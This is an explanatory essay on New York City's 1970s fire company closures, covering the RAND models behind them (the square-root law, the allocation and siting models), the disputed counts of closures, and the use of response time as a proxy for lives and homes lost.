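# The RAND-assisted fire company closures in 1970s New York and their lessons for allocating public resources with AI

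## The fire crisis, the RAND partnership and the companies that were closed

Between November 1972 and November 1975, New York City closed or moved about thirty of its roughly 375 fire companies. It chose many of them with the help of mathematical models from the New York City-RAND Institute, which the city had founded with the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank best known for its military work. Fires in the city peaked in the same years. Many of the affected companies served poor, mostly black and Puerto Rican neighborhoods in the South Bronx, Harlem and central Brooklyn, which lost a large part of their housing to fire and abandonment. How much of that loss the closures caused, if any, is still disputed. The number of companies closed or moved is also disputed, partly because people define a closed company differently.

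### Companies, alarms and second sections

A fire company is a crew with its vehicle. Engine companies pump water, while ladder companies search the building, rescue people and ventilate by opening roofs and windows to let smoke and heat escape. One firehouse may hold several companies, so the city could, and often did, close a company without closing the building. The department also ran squads, whose crews could do either job, and special units such as fireboats.

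An alarm is a call for help and need not involve a fire. In the 1960s many alarms came from street boxes with a lever, which gave the dispatcher only a location. The department therefore sent a large standard response of three engines, two ladders and a battalion chief, the officer in charge of a group of companies. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, whose father ran the department in those years, reproduces its 1969 figures in her rebuttal, *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*. Of 239,318 alarms, 72,060 were false and 47,006 were for burning rubbish. Another 47,492, about one in five, were for fires in buildings.

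Alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources stayed almost constant, according to *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004). Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour. RAND analysts quoted by Wolfe said that on a typical summer evening in the Bronx, about half the companies were already busy at eight o'clock, and that on peak evenings dispatchers often needed five minutes or more to send anyone.

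The department first responded by adding companies. It placed an extra company, called a second section, in the same firehouse as a badly overworked one to share the load. Engine 85, which joined Engine 82 on Intervale Avenue in the South Bronx in July 1967, was effectively a second section, although it had its own number. The department expected Engine 82's work to fall by half, but in 1968 Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city and Engine 85 was the second busiest.

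RAND's analysts traced this to the dispatching rules. Dispatchers sent the closest three engines and two ladders if that many were free, but at least one of each. On a busy night, often only one engine was free, so only one went. With Engine 85 in service, a second engine was free more often, so it went too, frequently to a trash fire or a false alarm that one crew could have handled. The total number of runs in the area rose, although Engine 85 was meant to spread the same number over more crews.

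The journalist Joe Flood took a more favorable view of the second sections in *The Fires*, his book about the closures. According to Wolfe, Flood argued that Engine 85 fought real fires on those extra runs and that the work of other companies did fall when second sections arrived. This argument is compatible with RAND's explanation of why Engine 82 stayed busy, which did not show that the neighborhood had no use for Engine 85.

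RAND's analysis led to a remedy called adaptive response, which meant sending fewer companies at first to alarms likely to be false or minor. A pilot program began in the South Bronx in November 1969, with two engines and one ladder as the first response between 3 p.m. and midnight.

Meanwhile the firefighters' unions were winning new companies through arbitration over workload. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, write that the arbitration forced the department to open sixteen fire companies in 1968, usually as second sections in ghetto neighborhoods. UFOA's *History of FDNY Units* (2018), a list from the fire officers' union, has only ten new engine and ladder companies for that year, eight of them second sections. Adding five battalion commands and a division brings the total to sixteen. The discrepancy is small, but similar discrepancies affect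 every total discussed below. In 1969 and 1970 the department also formed six tactical control units, part-time crews for the busiest hours. All six were gone by the end of 1972.

### The New York City-RAND Institute

John Lindsay became mayor in 1966 on a promise to reform the city's government, and he hired some fifty analysts to help. His budget director, Frederick Hayes, wanted even more analysis. Crime, drug use, garbage and fire alarms were all growing at what Hayes called an "appalling" rate. He asked the Ford Foundation to fund a RAND-like institution devoted to the city. When that didn't happen, he went to RAND itself, which was looking for work outside the military. Green and Kolesar date the partnership to late 1968, but they also write that RAND's contract with the Fire Department began in January of that year. The other early contracts covered police, housing and health.

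The Fire Project ran until the institute closed in September 1975. Military analysts from RAND's California headquarters staffed it at first. The institute then recruited specialists, mostly from Columbia University, in operations research, which applies mathematics to running organizations. These recruits rode to fires with the crews, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up five years of punch-card alarm records that nobody had ever analyzed. Their first big product was a computer simulation of the department at work. Later, simpler models estimated how average travel times in a region would change with the number of companies there, and these mattered more for the closures. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) described the recent company changes in New York as "based partially on this analysis."

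The project cost the city about $500,000 a year, less than the price of a single fire company. Its members claimed savings of more than $5 million a year, on an operating budget of $375 million. The savings figure comes from the team's own entry for a professional prize. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, a 1975 article by the joint team of RAND and the department, credits the savings to a package of changes that included the closures. Flood put the yearly cost of Engine 85 at $600,000. At that price, the six companies closed in 1972 would account for about $3.6 million, and the rest must have come from elsewhere. The figure also covers only the Fire Department's budget and does not subtract the cost of any extra fire damage.

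The institute closed soon after Lindsay left office. Abraham Beame, who was mayor by 1974, had run against Lindsay and then, as comptroller, openly opposed the RAND contracts. In 1974 the fire department founded its own Division of Planning and Operations Research to keep the models in use. Federal money from the Department of Housing and Urban Development helped spread the methods to other cities, including Yonkers, Trenton, Denver and Wilmington. New York was still using RAND's models, without RAND's involvement, when it closed seven more companies in November 1975. The Wallaces trace later cuts, in 1976, 1988 and 1989, to the same models.

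### John O'Hagan and the people who wrote about him

John O'Hagan became a firefighter in 1947 and chief of the department, its highest uniformed officer, in 1964. In October 1973 he became fire commissioner, the official in charge of the department, and kept that post under Beame. He was chief under Commissioner Robert Lowery when the first closures came in 1972, and as commissioner he ordered the closures of 1974 and 1975 himself. Green and Kolesar recall that he saw the RAND researchers as allies in "agendas that were his own."

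Most of what later readers know about the closures comes from people with a stake in them. The Wallaces are epidemiologists who obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and have campaigned against the closures ever since. They believe the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires. Flood makes a related case for general readers, blaming both RAND's models and O'Hagan's ambitions. Peter Kolesar helped build the models and is proud of them. Wolfe defends her father, O'Hagan, whom Flood made the villain of his book, using annual reports, court files and O'Hagan's journal of the fires he attended.

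These sources may still be right, but a bare total from any of them needs checking against records that nobody compiled to support an argument. Two federal judges described the 1972 and 1974 plans in their rulings on lawsuits challenging those plans. *Fire Company Locations of New York City* (Boucher, 2018) lists the dates when each company opened, moved and closed. The list is unofficial, and Wolfe took her count from a list on the same website, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

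### The closures in order

A hiring freeze that began in 1971 had already reduced the fire department's uniformed force by 429 men, or 3 percent, and in August 1972 the department cut its standard first response from three engines to two. On November 8, 1972, Lowery announced that in two weeks the department would disband six engine companies and move seven other engines and squads. Judge Stewart, who declined to stop the plan in *Maye v. Lindsay*, noted that two of the six companies to be disbanded and five of the seven to be moved were in what he called ghetto areas. He also noted that the city planned to eliminate twenty companies in all.

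Three of the six were Engines 2, 31 and 32, all in Manhattan, which closed on November 25, according to Boucher. Wolfe identifies two more: Engine 217-2, a second section in Brooklyn, and Engine 267, near the beach at Rockaway in Queens.

The moves varied widely. Ladder 27-2, a Bronx second section, became Ladder 58 at the same address, which changed little besides the number. Engine 233-2 in Brooklyn became a ladder company half a mile away. Engine 208 moved from Brooklyn to Staten Island, and Engine 88-2 left a busy part of the Bronx to become Engine 72 in Throgs Neck, a quiet district at the borough's edge. For people who lived near Engine 88's firehouse, that last move was almost the same as a closure. According to Flood's figures, which Wolfe quotes to dispute them, Engine 88 then went from the thirty-ninth busiest engine in the city to the sixteenth.

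Two Bronx second sections closed in early 1974, between the well-known rounds of closures. Boucher gives the dates as January 17 for Engine 41-2 and March 23 for Engine 50-2. Wolfe lists both as closed in 1974, but elsewhere in the same document she allows for only one closure between early 1973 and late 1974. The UFOA treats both as re-formed, as Engine 66 and Ladder 61. But it dates Ladder 61 to 1972, two years before the section it supposedly came from closed, so at least that entry is doubtful.

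Beame had announced twelve closures to help balance the budget. Wolfe writes that O'Hagan got the number down to eight by giving up two small fireboats and several auxiliary units. On November 27, 1974, O'Hagan ordered the eight companies to close on December 14. Judge Cannella (1974) refused to block the order in *Towns v. Beame*. The plaintiffs' witnesses had testified that seven of the eight companies served areas where minority residents made up 90 to 99 percent of the population. After a quick look at census material, Cannella doubted that more than five did, and he named Engines 13, 203 and 272 as the ones that probably did not. Four of the other five were probably second sections, since Wolfe dates the end of Engine 91-2 and Ladders 17-2, 26-2 and 103-2 to 1974.

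On July 2, 1975, at the height of its fiscal crisis, the city laid off 1,600 firefighters and closed 21 fire companies. State money arrived two days later and 14 of the companies reopened. The other seven reopened about two weeks after that. These are Wolfe's numbers, and Boucher's dates match this pattern for five Manhattan engines, three of which were closed for two days and two for seventeen. Eight of the 21 companies were in Manhattan, six in Brooklyn, four in Queens and two on Staten Island. The Bronx had one, Engine 89, and it reopened. Wolfe quotes Flood as saying that 26 companies closed, five more than Wolfe counts, and that only 13 of them reopened within a week.

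In November 1975, seven companies closed, this time with no quick reopening. Two each were in Brooklyn, Manhattan and Queens, and one was on Staten Island. Engine 27 in Lower Manhattan had closed on July 2 and reopened on July 4 before it closed for good on November 22.

Added together, and leaving out July's temporary closures, these dated events come to 23 companies disbanded and seven moved.

### Why the totals differ

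| Who counts | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, as Wolfe reports him | 34 closed | Busy units in high-fire neighborhoods in the 1970s; includes some that the city moved or re-formed |
| Wallace and Wallace | 10 percent of all companies, or about 37 | Closures and permanent moves together |
| Green and Kolesar | 24 locations closed, 10 companies disbanded | Several waves of cuts up to 1978; no list of companies |
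| Wolfe | 23 opened, 28 disbanded | Engine and ladder companies, 1965 to 1977; special units left out |

Much of the gap comes from companies that were moved. The Wallaces include moves openly, while Flood includes them without always saying so. He discusses twelve companies as closed second sections, but Wolfe finds that the city closed seven and re-formed the other five elsewhere in the same borough, four of them within three quarters of a mile. She is right that these were not all closures, but the Throgs Neck case shows why leaving out every move would be just as misleading.

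Green and Kolesar's figure of ten disbanded companies is the weakest of the four totals and the hardest to reconcile with the closures themselves. The city disbanded six companies in November 1972 and eight in December 1974, which already makes fourteen. If they counted only the years after 1972, the eight from 1974 and the seven from November 1975 would make fifteen. Perhaps they left out second sections, or companies that the city later re-formed, but they do not explain the figure.

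Wolfe's count gives the mildest picture, a net loss of five companies in thirteen years. It depends heavily on where she starts and what she leaves out. Because she begins in 1965, companies that the city opened while it was still expanding, up to 1970, cancel out companies that it closed after 1972. Her special units, which she tallies separately, went from 25 opened to 45 disbanded, and with them the net loss is 25. Some of those units have little bearing on tenement fires, such as the fireboats and a crew that refilled air tanks. The squads and tactical control units did fight such fires, though. Units also crossed from one tally to the other: the UFOA records that Engine 85 began as Squad 9, and Ladder 59 came partly from Squad 6, so that a special unit could disappear and come back as a gain in engine and ladder companies. (Her borough figures for openings add up to 21, too, and not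 to 23.)

Wolfe also cites a figure that avoids most of these problems. During the fiscal crisis, the number of fire companies fell by 7 percent, while the department's workforce fell by 19 percent. Seven percent of 375 is about 26, close to the 23 closures with known dates.

By Wolfe's count, the Bronx gained ten fire companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977, while Manhattan gained two and lost nine. The only lasting Bronx closures that she or Boucher places in the rounds of 1972 to 1975 are three second sections closed in 1974, Engines 41-2 and 50-2 and Ladder 17-2. But borough totals don't reflect moves within the Bronx, such as Engine 88-2's to Throgs Neck, or the increase in building fires there from 10,937 in 1969 to 13,996 in 1976. Judge Stewart's opinion has the nearest thing to a direct count for the neighborhoods at the center of the dispute. Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant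 together had 72 engines before the changes of November 1972, and the city's plan left them with 67.

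## How the models produced a list of companies to close

The Fire Department used RAND's formulas to estimate how much farther its crews would travel in each part of the city with one company fewer, then compared the results across regions. Most of the arithmetic needed only a desk calculator. The department's own officers, not a computer, then picked the companies to close. The outcome depended heavily on which regions the department compared, and on whether it counted a longer trip once for the whole district or once for every fire there.

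### The square-root law

Peter Kolesar, one of the Columbia recruits, spent days in a room at RAND papered from floor to ceiling with maps of firehouses and fires. He had studied under B. O. Koopman, whose mathematical laws of search had improved the hunt for submarines in the Second World War, and he wondered aloud why fire protection had no general law of that kind. Edward Blum, who led the Fire Project, answered at once that response distance goes down with the square root of the number of companies. When Kolesar asked how he knew, Blum replied, "It's simple: Distance is the square root of area." Green and Kolesar, who tell the story, add that the team then needed months to develop and test the idea. The result appeared in Kolesar and Blum's *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973). In its simplest form it reads:

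D = k√(A/n)

D is the average distance, in miles, from a fire to the closest free company of a given type. A is the area of the region in square miles, n is the number of free companies in it, and k is a constant.

To see why this works, suppose n companies are evenly spaced across a region of A square miles. Each covers A/n square miles, and a square patch of that size has sides √(A/n) miles long. If the patches shrink but keep their shape, every distance inside them, including the average trip from firehouse to fire, shrinks in proportion to the side. With four times as many companies, each patch has a quarter of the area and half the width, so the average trip is half as long.

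The constant k depends on the street layout and on how the firehouses are spread out. On a right-angled street grid with a firehouse in the middle of each square patch, the average trip is half the side of the patch, so k is 0.5. If the firehouses are placed at random, k is about 0.63. RAND's figure was about 0.55 for the closest fire company and about 0.94 for the second-closest. According to *The Deployment of Emergency Services* (Walker, 1975), a guide to RAND's models for other cities, k varied little between regions or even between cities.

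The mathematical proof assumes conditions that no city meets: an endless region, evenly or randomly placed firehouses, and fires equally likely everywhere. The law still holds without them, largely because average distances are not very sensitive to layout. *On Insensitivities in Urban Redistricting and Facility Location* (1972) gives a calculation in which the best possible siting cuts average travel time by only 25 percent compared with random siting. Larson (1971), in *Response of Emergency Units*, found that even moderate-sized barriers, such as rivers, add less than 10 percent to the average distance, and that one-way streets add two block lengths.

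But 25 percent is a lot compared with the effect of a single closure, because removing one company out of eight raises the average distance by only 7 percent. It could matter more whether that company had close neighbors on every side or covered an isolated corner alone, which the formula does not account for. Walker describes the formula as an approximate tool for planning whole areas. The department could use it to compare districts, but not to choose between two firehouses a mile apart.

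The law also implies diminishing returns. Going from two companies to one raises the average distance by 41 percent, from four to three by 15 percent, and from twenty to nineteen by less than 3 percent. An analyst who looks only for the smallest increase in average distance will therefore usually choose to close a company in a district where companies are already close together.

### Busy companies and travel times

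Because n counts only free companies, the analysts had to subtract the busy ones. They estimated the average number of busy companies by multiplying λ, the number of alarms per hour, by ES, the expected company-hours spent on each alarm. If a district with eight engines has six alarms an hour, and each takes half an hour of engine time, three engines are busy on average and five are free. Kolesar and Blum showed that this average was good enough to use in the square-root law, so the analysts did not have to model the waiting lines minute by minute. Walker adds the condition that more than two companies must be free on average.

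The department cared about minutes more than miles, so the team also needed a way to turn distance into time. The formula in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) comes from a simple picture of an engine that gains speed at a steady rate a, and loses it at the same rate as it arrives. On a short trip the engine speeds up for half the distance and brakes for the other half. Each half takes √(D/a), so the whole trip takes:

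T = 2√(D/a)

On a longer trip the engine reaches its cruising speed, v. Speeding up and braking take v/a each and together use up v²/a of the distance, and the engine covers the rest at speed v. The total is:

T = v/a + D/v

Trips count as long when they exceed the distance v²/a. Walker gives average values from several cities, measured in miles and minutes: T = 2.10√D up to 0.38 miles and T = 0.65 + 1.70D beyond that. These figures imply a cruising speed of about 35 miles an hour, which the engine takes 39 seconds to reach. A half-mile trip takes a minute and a half. A full mile takes about 2 minutes 20 seconds, less than twice as long, because the engine spends more of the trip at full speed. The insurance rating organization ISO still uses the equation to estimate travel times, according to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, a guide for Tennessee's towns.

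Kolesar (1975), in *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, put the pieces together in one formula for a whole region:

ET = α + β[A/(n − λES)]^γ

ET is the expected travel time, n is now the number of engines stationed in the region, and n − λES is the average number free. Kolesar estimated the constants α, β and γ for New York. The two earlier formulas give a rough idea of what γ should be. Distance rises with the square root of the area per free engine. If every trip were long, time would rise linearly with distance and γ would be one half. If every trip were short, time would rise with the square root of distance and γ would be one quarter.

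In this formula, closing a company has the same effect as keeping one more company busy, so freeing a busy company cancels out a closure. In November 1972, the department introduced adaptive response in the areas with the most fires, alongside its closures and moves, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. Adaptive response reduced ES, so it could offset a closure. Suppose a district has eight engines, three of them busy. If the city closes one engine company and adaptive response lowers the average number of busy engines to two, five are still free and the predicted travel time stays the same. Someone waiting for the first engine would wait no longer, but the district would have seven engines to send to a very large fire instead of eight.

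### Hazard regions and the search of 1974

The department sorted the city into hazard regions, grouping areas by their buildings and alarm patterns, and compared each region only with others of the same type. Comparing a block of old tenements with a street of detached houses would not have made sense, because a fire in a detached house has less to burn and can trap fewer people.

For the 1972 changes, the RAND team looked for areas where response times were short enough that the city could close a company and still leave response times "as good as or better than other regions of the same hazard." Thomson (2012), in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes this rule from a 1975 article by the team. The team described the result as a more equitable distribution of companies, meaning that places with similar hazards would have similar response times.

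O'Hagan described the 1974 version in an affidavit that Judge Cannella quoted and accepted in *Towns v. Beame*. His staff had surveyed the whole city and found seven types of fire hazard in 21 regions. They used an allocation model developed by RAND and the department's analysts to find regions where average response times were "disproportionately lower" than in similar regions. They chose companies to close in those regions after calculating how each closure would affect response distances, response times and workloads. O'Hagan also swore that the companies near each one on the list had enough capacity to cover for it.

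This procedure sensibly kept the department from taking companies out of a tenement district merely because engines took longer to reach fires in the suburbs. But in 1972 the department moved Engine 88-2 from a busy part of the Bronx to quiet Throgs Neck. Unless it had put those two areas in the same hazard type, it must have had some other reason for the move.

The weakness of this comparison is that it was purely relative, so it could turn up candidates for closure whether the city had too many fire companies or far too few. The 21 regions were divided into seven types, an average of three per type, and one region in any group of three will almost always have the shortest response times. Even if all the regions of burning tenements needed more engines, the one with the shortest response times would still appear to have an engine to spare. The passage that Cannella quotes also includes no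 threshold for how much lower a response time had to be to count as disproportionate.

A second problem, according to Thomson, is that districts with short response times also tend to have many fires. In good years the city adds companies where there are most fires, which shortens response times there. In bad years those short response times make the same districts candidates for cuts. Thomson mapped the six companies that the city closed in 2003 and twenty more that the department proposed to close in 2011, and 21 of the 26 were in or right next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. The department had different criteria by then, so these maps can't explain the choices of the 1970s. But the second sections, which the department added in the 1960s and began to close in the 1970s, fit the pattern.

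### Two districts and one closure

An invented example shows how much the choice of which company to close depends on the aim. Districts A and B each cover four square miles, with the same hazard type and a k of 0.6. A has eight companies and 6,000 fires a year, while B has four companies and 1,000 fires. The city has to close one company. The example assumes for now that every company is free when a fire starts.

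| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies now | 8 | 4 |
| Fires a year | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Average distance now | 0.424 miles | 0.600 miles |
| Average distance with one company fewer | 0.454 miles | 0.693 miles |
| Extra distance per fire | 0.029 miles | 0.093 miles |
| Extra distance over a year's fires | 176 miles | 93 miles |

A city that wants equal response times would close a company in A, because crews there have shorter trips than crews in B and would still have shorter trips after the closure. Closing a company in B would widen the gap, with trips of 0.693 miles in B and 0.424 miles in A.

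A city that wants the shortest total distance to all its fires closes a company in B. A closure lengthens each trip three times as much in B as in A, but A has six times as many fires. Minimizing total travel time leads to the same choice. With average values from several cities, a closure adds about 3 seconds per fire in A or about 9.5 seconds in B, which comes to 5 hours of extra waiting a year in A or 2.6 hours in B.

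Both cities applied the same law to the same data correctly, but they chose different goals. The equalizing city's rule entitles residents of A and B to the same response time, however rarely B has a fire, while the other city's rule gives every fire the same weight, wherever it starts. O'Hagan's search for regions with shorter response times than others of their type follows the equalizing rule, which in this example takes the company from the district with most of the fires.

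The answer changes again when the calculation accounts for busy companies. Suppose half of A's companies are out on calls at any moment, and none of B's are. Then A has four free companies, the same number as B, and the average distance is 0.6 miles in both. Losing a company now adds 0.093 miles per fire in either place. Equality is no longer a reason to cut A, and the case for cutting B is stronger, because closing a company in A would now add 557 miles a year.

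In the Bronx, about half the companies were out on calls on a typical summer evening, so the choice of hours to include in the calculation mattered a great deal. Walker reports that RAND graphed response distance by season and time of day for its long-range planning work, so the analysts knew about the problem. But O'Hagan's description of the 1974 search mentions only an average response time. The department also could not close a company for the quiet hours alone, because it kept the same number on duty around the clock. RAND proposed several ways to match the number of crews to the evening peak, but according to Green and Kolesar, the firefighters' union defeated them all.

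### Rider's allocation model

Walker (1974), in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, put a similar puzzle to the institute's trustees in May 1974. He asked them to imagine ten fire companies and two regions of about equal size, one with many alarms and one with few. Total response time would be shortest with eight companies in the busy region and two in the quiet one, but response times would be equal with five in each. Walker told them that there was no single correct answer and that fire departments generally compromised.

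He objected to the 8–2 split, saying that people in the quiet region paid taxes too, probably more than people in the busy one, and should not be "so severely penalized for being careful." He was attributing the number of fires to how careful people are. Old wiring, crowded buildings and neglectful landlords also cause fires, and a tenant can do little about them.

Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, developed a model in 1972 and 1973 that let the department choose its own compromise. The user entered the total number of companies and a trade-off parameter, P. The program first gave each region enough companies to handle its average workload, and then distributed the rest according to P. According to Walker, the settings worked like this:

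- With P at 0, average travel times came out equal in all regions.
- With P at 1, the average travel time to all incidents in the city was as short as possible.
- Values between 0 and 1 gave a compromise between those two aims.
- Very large values evened out the companies' workloads.

The program then printed the travel times and workloads for each region, and the user could try another value of P. A run cost about twenty cents.

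Thomas (1977), in *Application of Fire Protection Models in Urban Planning*, a master's thesis, gives the general form of the calculation. The program looks for the allocation with the smallest weighted sum of regional travel times, after raising each travel time to a power that depends on P. If that power is 1/P, the settings above follow from the mathematics:

minimize Σ wᵢTᵢ^(1/P)

Here Tᵢ is the average travel time in region i and wᵢ is the region's weight, for example its number of fires. When P is 1, the sum is the total travel time to all fires. As P approaches zero, the power grows very large and the slowest region outweighs all the others in the sum, so the best allocation speeds up the slowest region until no region is slower than the rest. As P becomes very large, the power approaches zero, and the square-root law leads to an allocation in proportion to the number of fires, which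 gives every company about the same amount of work.

When distance replaces time and every company is available, this formula divides the twelve companies between districts A and B 6–6 if P is near 0, 9–3 if P is 1, and 10–2 if P is very large. The existing 8–4 division lies between the first two.

Rider (1976), in *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York City*, reports that one value of P produced an allocation close to the city's actual one. A city could apply the value that matches its past choices to the cuts, but more than one value may fit. In the example, setting P to 0.3 or to 0.45 gives the same 8–4 division of twelve companies. With only eleven companies to place, a P of 0.3 gives 7–4 and the closure falls on A, while a P of 0.45 gives 8–3 and the closure falls on B. Someone still has to choose among the values that fit the existing allocation.

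None of the accounts of the 1974 closures gives the value of P the department used. If O'Hagan's staff looked for regions with unusually short response times, as he swore they did, they were working near the equalizing end of the range, at least within each hazard type.

The total number of companies was always an input to the model. As Thomas notes, the model did not address how much fire protection a city should have. In 1974 Beame and O'Hagan settled the size of the cut through bargaining, and the department then used the model to decide where to make the eight closures.

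### The firehouse-siting model

Rider's model worked with whole regions, so the department needed another tool, the firehouse-siting model, to compare individual firehouses. The user entered the coordinates of each firehouse and alarm box, taken from a grid laid over a map of the city. For every box, the program estimated the distance to each company, usually by multiplying the straight-line distance by 1.15, and turned it into a travel time with the curve for short and long trips. It then did the same for a proposed arrangement of companies and printed the two sets of results side by side.

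A planner had to think of an arrangement of fire companies and then use the program to see its effects, because the program did not suggest closures itself. Green and Kolesar call the program the simplest of the team's models, and also the most influential and long-lived.

One of the model's most useful features was a separate set of results for what RAND called the affected region, which included only the alarm boxes whose travel times would change. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey, Goldring and Geyer, 1993) describes how Arthur Swersey, a former member of the RAND team, and his colleagues used the model in 1990 and 1991 to look for a company that New Haven, Connecticut, could do without. Closing Engine 9 would have added less than five seconds to the first engine's average travel time across the city, but about 45 seconds in the area where Engine 9 was the closest engine.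 Swersey and colleagues call the citywide figure misleading because travel times in most of the city would not have changed.

Local delays are even harder to see in a citywide average when the city is as large as New York. If a closure adds 45 seconds to trips in an area with one hundredth of the city's fires, the citywide average rises by less than half a second. The risk from a delay also depends on the number of fires in the area. Swersey and his colleagues judged that New Haven could close Engine 9 with little risk, partly because its area had only about two serious fires a year. The same delay in the South Bronx of the 1970s would have affected far more fires.

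The siting model also assumed that every company was always in its firehouse and ready to go, a limitation that mattered more in New York than elsewhere. Walker considered this assumption acceptable where the average company was free at least 90 percent of the time. New Haven easily met that standard, since its busiest engine was out only 4.5 percent of the time, but availability in the Bronx on a summer evening was far below it. For cities with very high alarm rates, Walker recommended the much more elaborate computer simulation.

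This assumption mattered particularly for second sections. If both companies in a firehouse are always at home, the second never gets to a fire before the first could have, so in the siting model, closing it would add nothing to the first engine's travel time at any alarm box in the city. The loss would show up only in the travel times of later-arriving engines and in the workload figures. The square-root law errs in the opposite direction if an analyst counts a second section as one more company in n. That treats the section as if it had its own firehouse, and so overstates the distance it saves when all the companies are at home. Kolesar and Blum avoided this error by stating their law in terms of the number of locations. The main purpose of a second section was to be there when the first company was out, and a planner could see the value of that only by looking at the busy hours.

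### The tools behind each round

| Round | Tool | What the department used it for |
|---|---|---|
| November 1972: six companies disbanded, seven moved | Square-root law | Principal model for the whole plan |
| December 1974: eight closed | Rider's allocation model | Finding the regions that should lose companies |
| July 1975: 21 closed, all reopened within weeks | Rider's allocation model | Finding the regions, in June |
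| November 1975: seven closed | RAND's models, possibly including the siting model | No account gives the details |

The first three rows come from Walker, and O'Hagan's affidavit also supports the second row. No source mentions a tool being used to choose the two Bronx second sections that closed early in 1974, although Rider's model already existed by then.

The last row is the least certain. Green and Kolesar write that the siting model played a central role in New York's later closures, without saying which ones, and they date the model to 1975. Walker, who helped create it, says the team programmed and tested it in 1973 and 1974. In his September 1975 guide, he names four smaller cities where it had been the main tool: Yonkers, Jersey City, Wilmington and Trenton. The two accounts are consistent if New York adopted the siting model only after the guide appeared. In that case, the November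 1975 closures were the first in which it could have played a part.

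## Choosing the measure: response time in place of lives and homes

The models behind the closures rated every plan by how far, or for how long, fire companies would have to travel. None estimated how many more people would die or how many more homes would burn. Response time was a proxy, an easily measured quantity that analysts use in place of the outcome that matters. The RAND team had good practical reasons for using it, but when the city closed the companies, nobody knew how much harm an extra minute did.

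### Why the analysts used response time

Fire deaths in New York peaked in 1970, when 310 people died. Wolfe gives the breakdown:

| Type of fire | Fires | Fires in which someone died | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 32,342 | 212 | 249 |
| Commercial buildings | 6,439 | 12 | 35 |
| Public spaces | 1,941 | 8 | 8 |
| Vacant buildings | 7,024 | 3 | 3 |
| Rubbish and other fires | 79,503 | 12 | 15 |

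Only about one building fire in 200 killed anyone, and the city had fewer fatal fires that year than it had fire companies. These numbers are too small to help much in choosing between two firehouses. A district with four fatal fires in a typical year will often have two or six by chance, so a rise from four to five after a closure would be almost no evidence that the closure was to blame.

Some deaths also have causes that firehouse locations don't affect. Fire Engineering's *New York Designs Door-to-Door Effort To Cut Fire Deaths* describes people who died in 1978 because nobody called the department in time, or because they went back into a burning building for a pet or valuables. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses how to handle deaths as rare but important events, and uses "internal" performance measures as proxies for "global" ones.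 Travel time is internal because it describes the department's operations, while deaths and damage are global because they describe what happens to the city.

Property damage was also hard to use, because records were poor. As late as 2008, the department assigned Thomson to find a way to report it. She obtained five years of data on insurance payouts, but the city never published them. Ranking districts by payouts would in any case have undercounted poor tenants' losses in tenement fires. Thomson cites an estimate that only about 43 percent of American renters had insurance in 2008, and the share in New York was probably lower.

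Even with perfect records of past losses, the department could not have known what would happen under an untried plan. Experiments with the number of companies would have been "too expensive or dangerous," as Green and Kolesar put it, but a planner could calculate travel times for an untried plan in an afternoon. Walker adds that travel time is generally the only part of response time that changes when a city moves its companies.

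The remaining parts of response time can still change for other reasons, which makes a published average hard to interpret. In 2009, New York's average fell to 4 minutes and 3 seconds, the lowest on record and 13 seconds faster than the year before. According to Insurance Journal (2009), the fire commissioner partly credited a new dispatch program, which assigned firefighters as soon as the operator had a location instead of after further questions. With a gain like that, a city could close fire companies and still report a faster average.

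### The unknown size of the effect

In their 1975 article on the project, the RAND team and the Fire Department presumed that shorter response times would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted in Thomson). Homer Bishop, one of the article's seven authors, worked for the department, so the admission came from both organizations.

Knowing only that faster is better is enough to choose between two plans if one of them is at least as fast everywhere. It isn't enough for a closure, which makes some people wait longer in return for money. The city then needs to know roughly how much harm the delay will do:

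extra harm per year = fires per year × extra minutes per fire × harm per minute

RAND's models estimated how many minutes a closure would add to response times, and the department's records contained the number of fires. Nobody knew how much harm each extra minute did, so nobody could say how many lives or homes would be lost. But the department could still have compared districts with similar buildings by multiplying the extra minutes by the number of fires, assuming that a minute did about as much harm in each district. O'Hagan compared average response times instead in his 1974 search, though the missing evidence about harm did not force him to.

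The institute tried to fill the gap with the RAND report *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which used data from 115,000 building fires in New York between 1968 and 1970. The report counted a fire as serious if it destroyed more than 15 percent of the building's contents. An estimated 3 to 7 percent of fires were already serious when the dispatcher sent the first company. In nine of the ten cases examined, the share that were serious when the first company arrived rose with the distance the company had traveled. In wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, the share typically rose by about 5 percent per mile.

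That last figure could mean that the share of fires that are serious rises by 5 percent of itself per mile, or by five percentage points per mile. In a district with 1,000 building fires a year, 5 percent of them serious, a closure that adds a tenth of a mile to the average trip would cause one extra serious fire every four years under the first reading and five every year under the second. The first is more likely, because RAND also reported that the share of fires that were serious at dispatch was "10 percent smaller" for telephone alarms than for street-box alarms, and a share of 3 to 7 percent cannot fall by ten percentage points.

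On that reading, the study supports the view that a slightly longer trip by the first company did little damage. But it measured distance, so it could not capture the minutes an alarm waited on a busy evening before any company set out. It also counted only the damage done before the first company arrived, which left out any further damage if that crew had to wait for a second engine. RAND published these findings in 1977, after the closures of 1972 to 1975.

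"Fire Casualties and Their Relation to Fire Company Response Distance and Demographic Factors" had appeared in the journal *Fire Technology* a year earlier. Wolfe cites it for the claim that deaths per building fire did not increase between 1967 and 1972. She adds that the article explains why deaths are a difficult measure of relative risk across the city. A steady ratio over those years is weak evidence about the closures' effects, because the closures began only in the last weeks of 1972. The ratio would also stay the same if fires and deaths both doubled.

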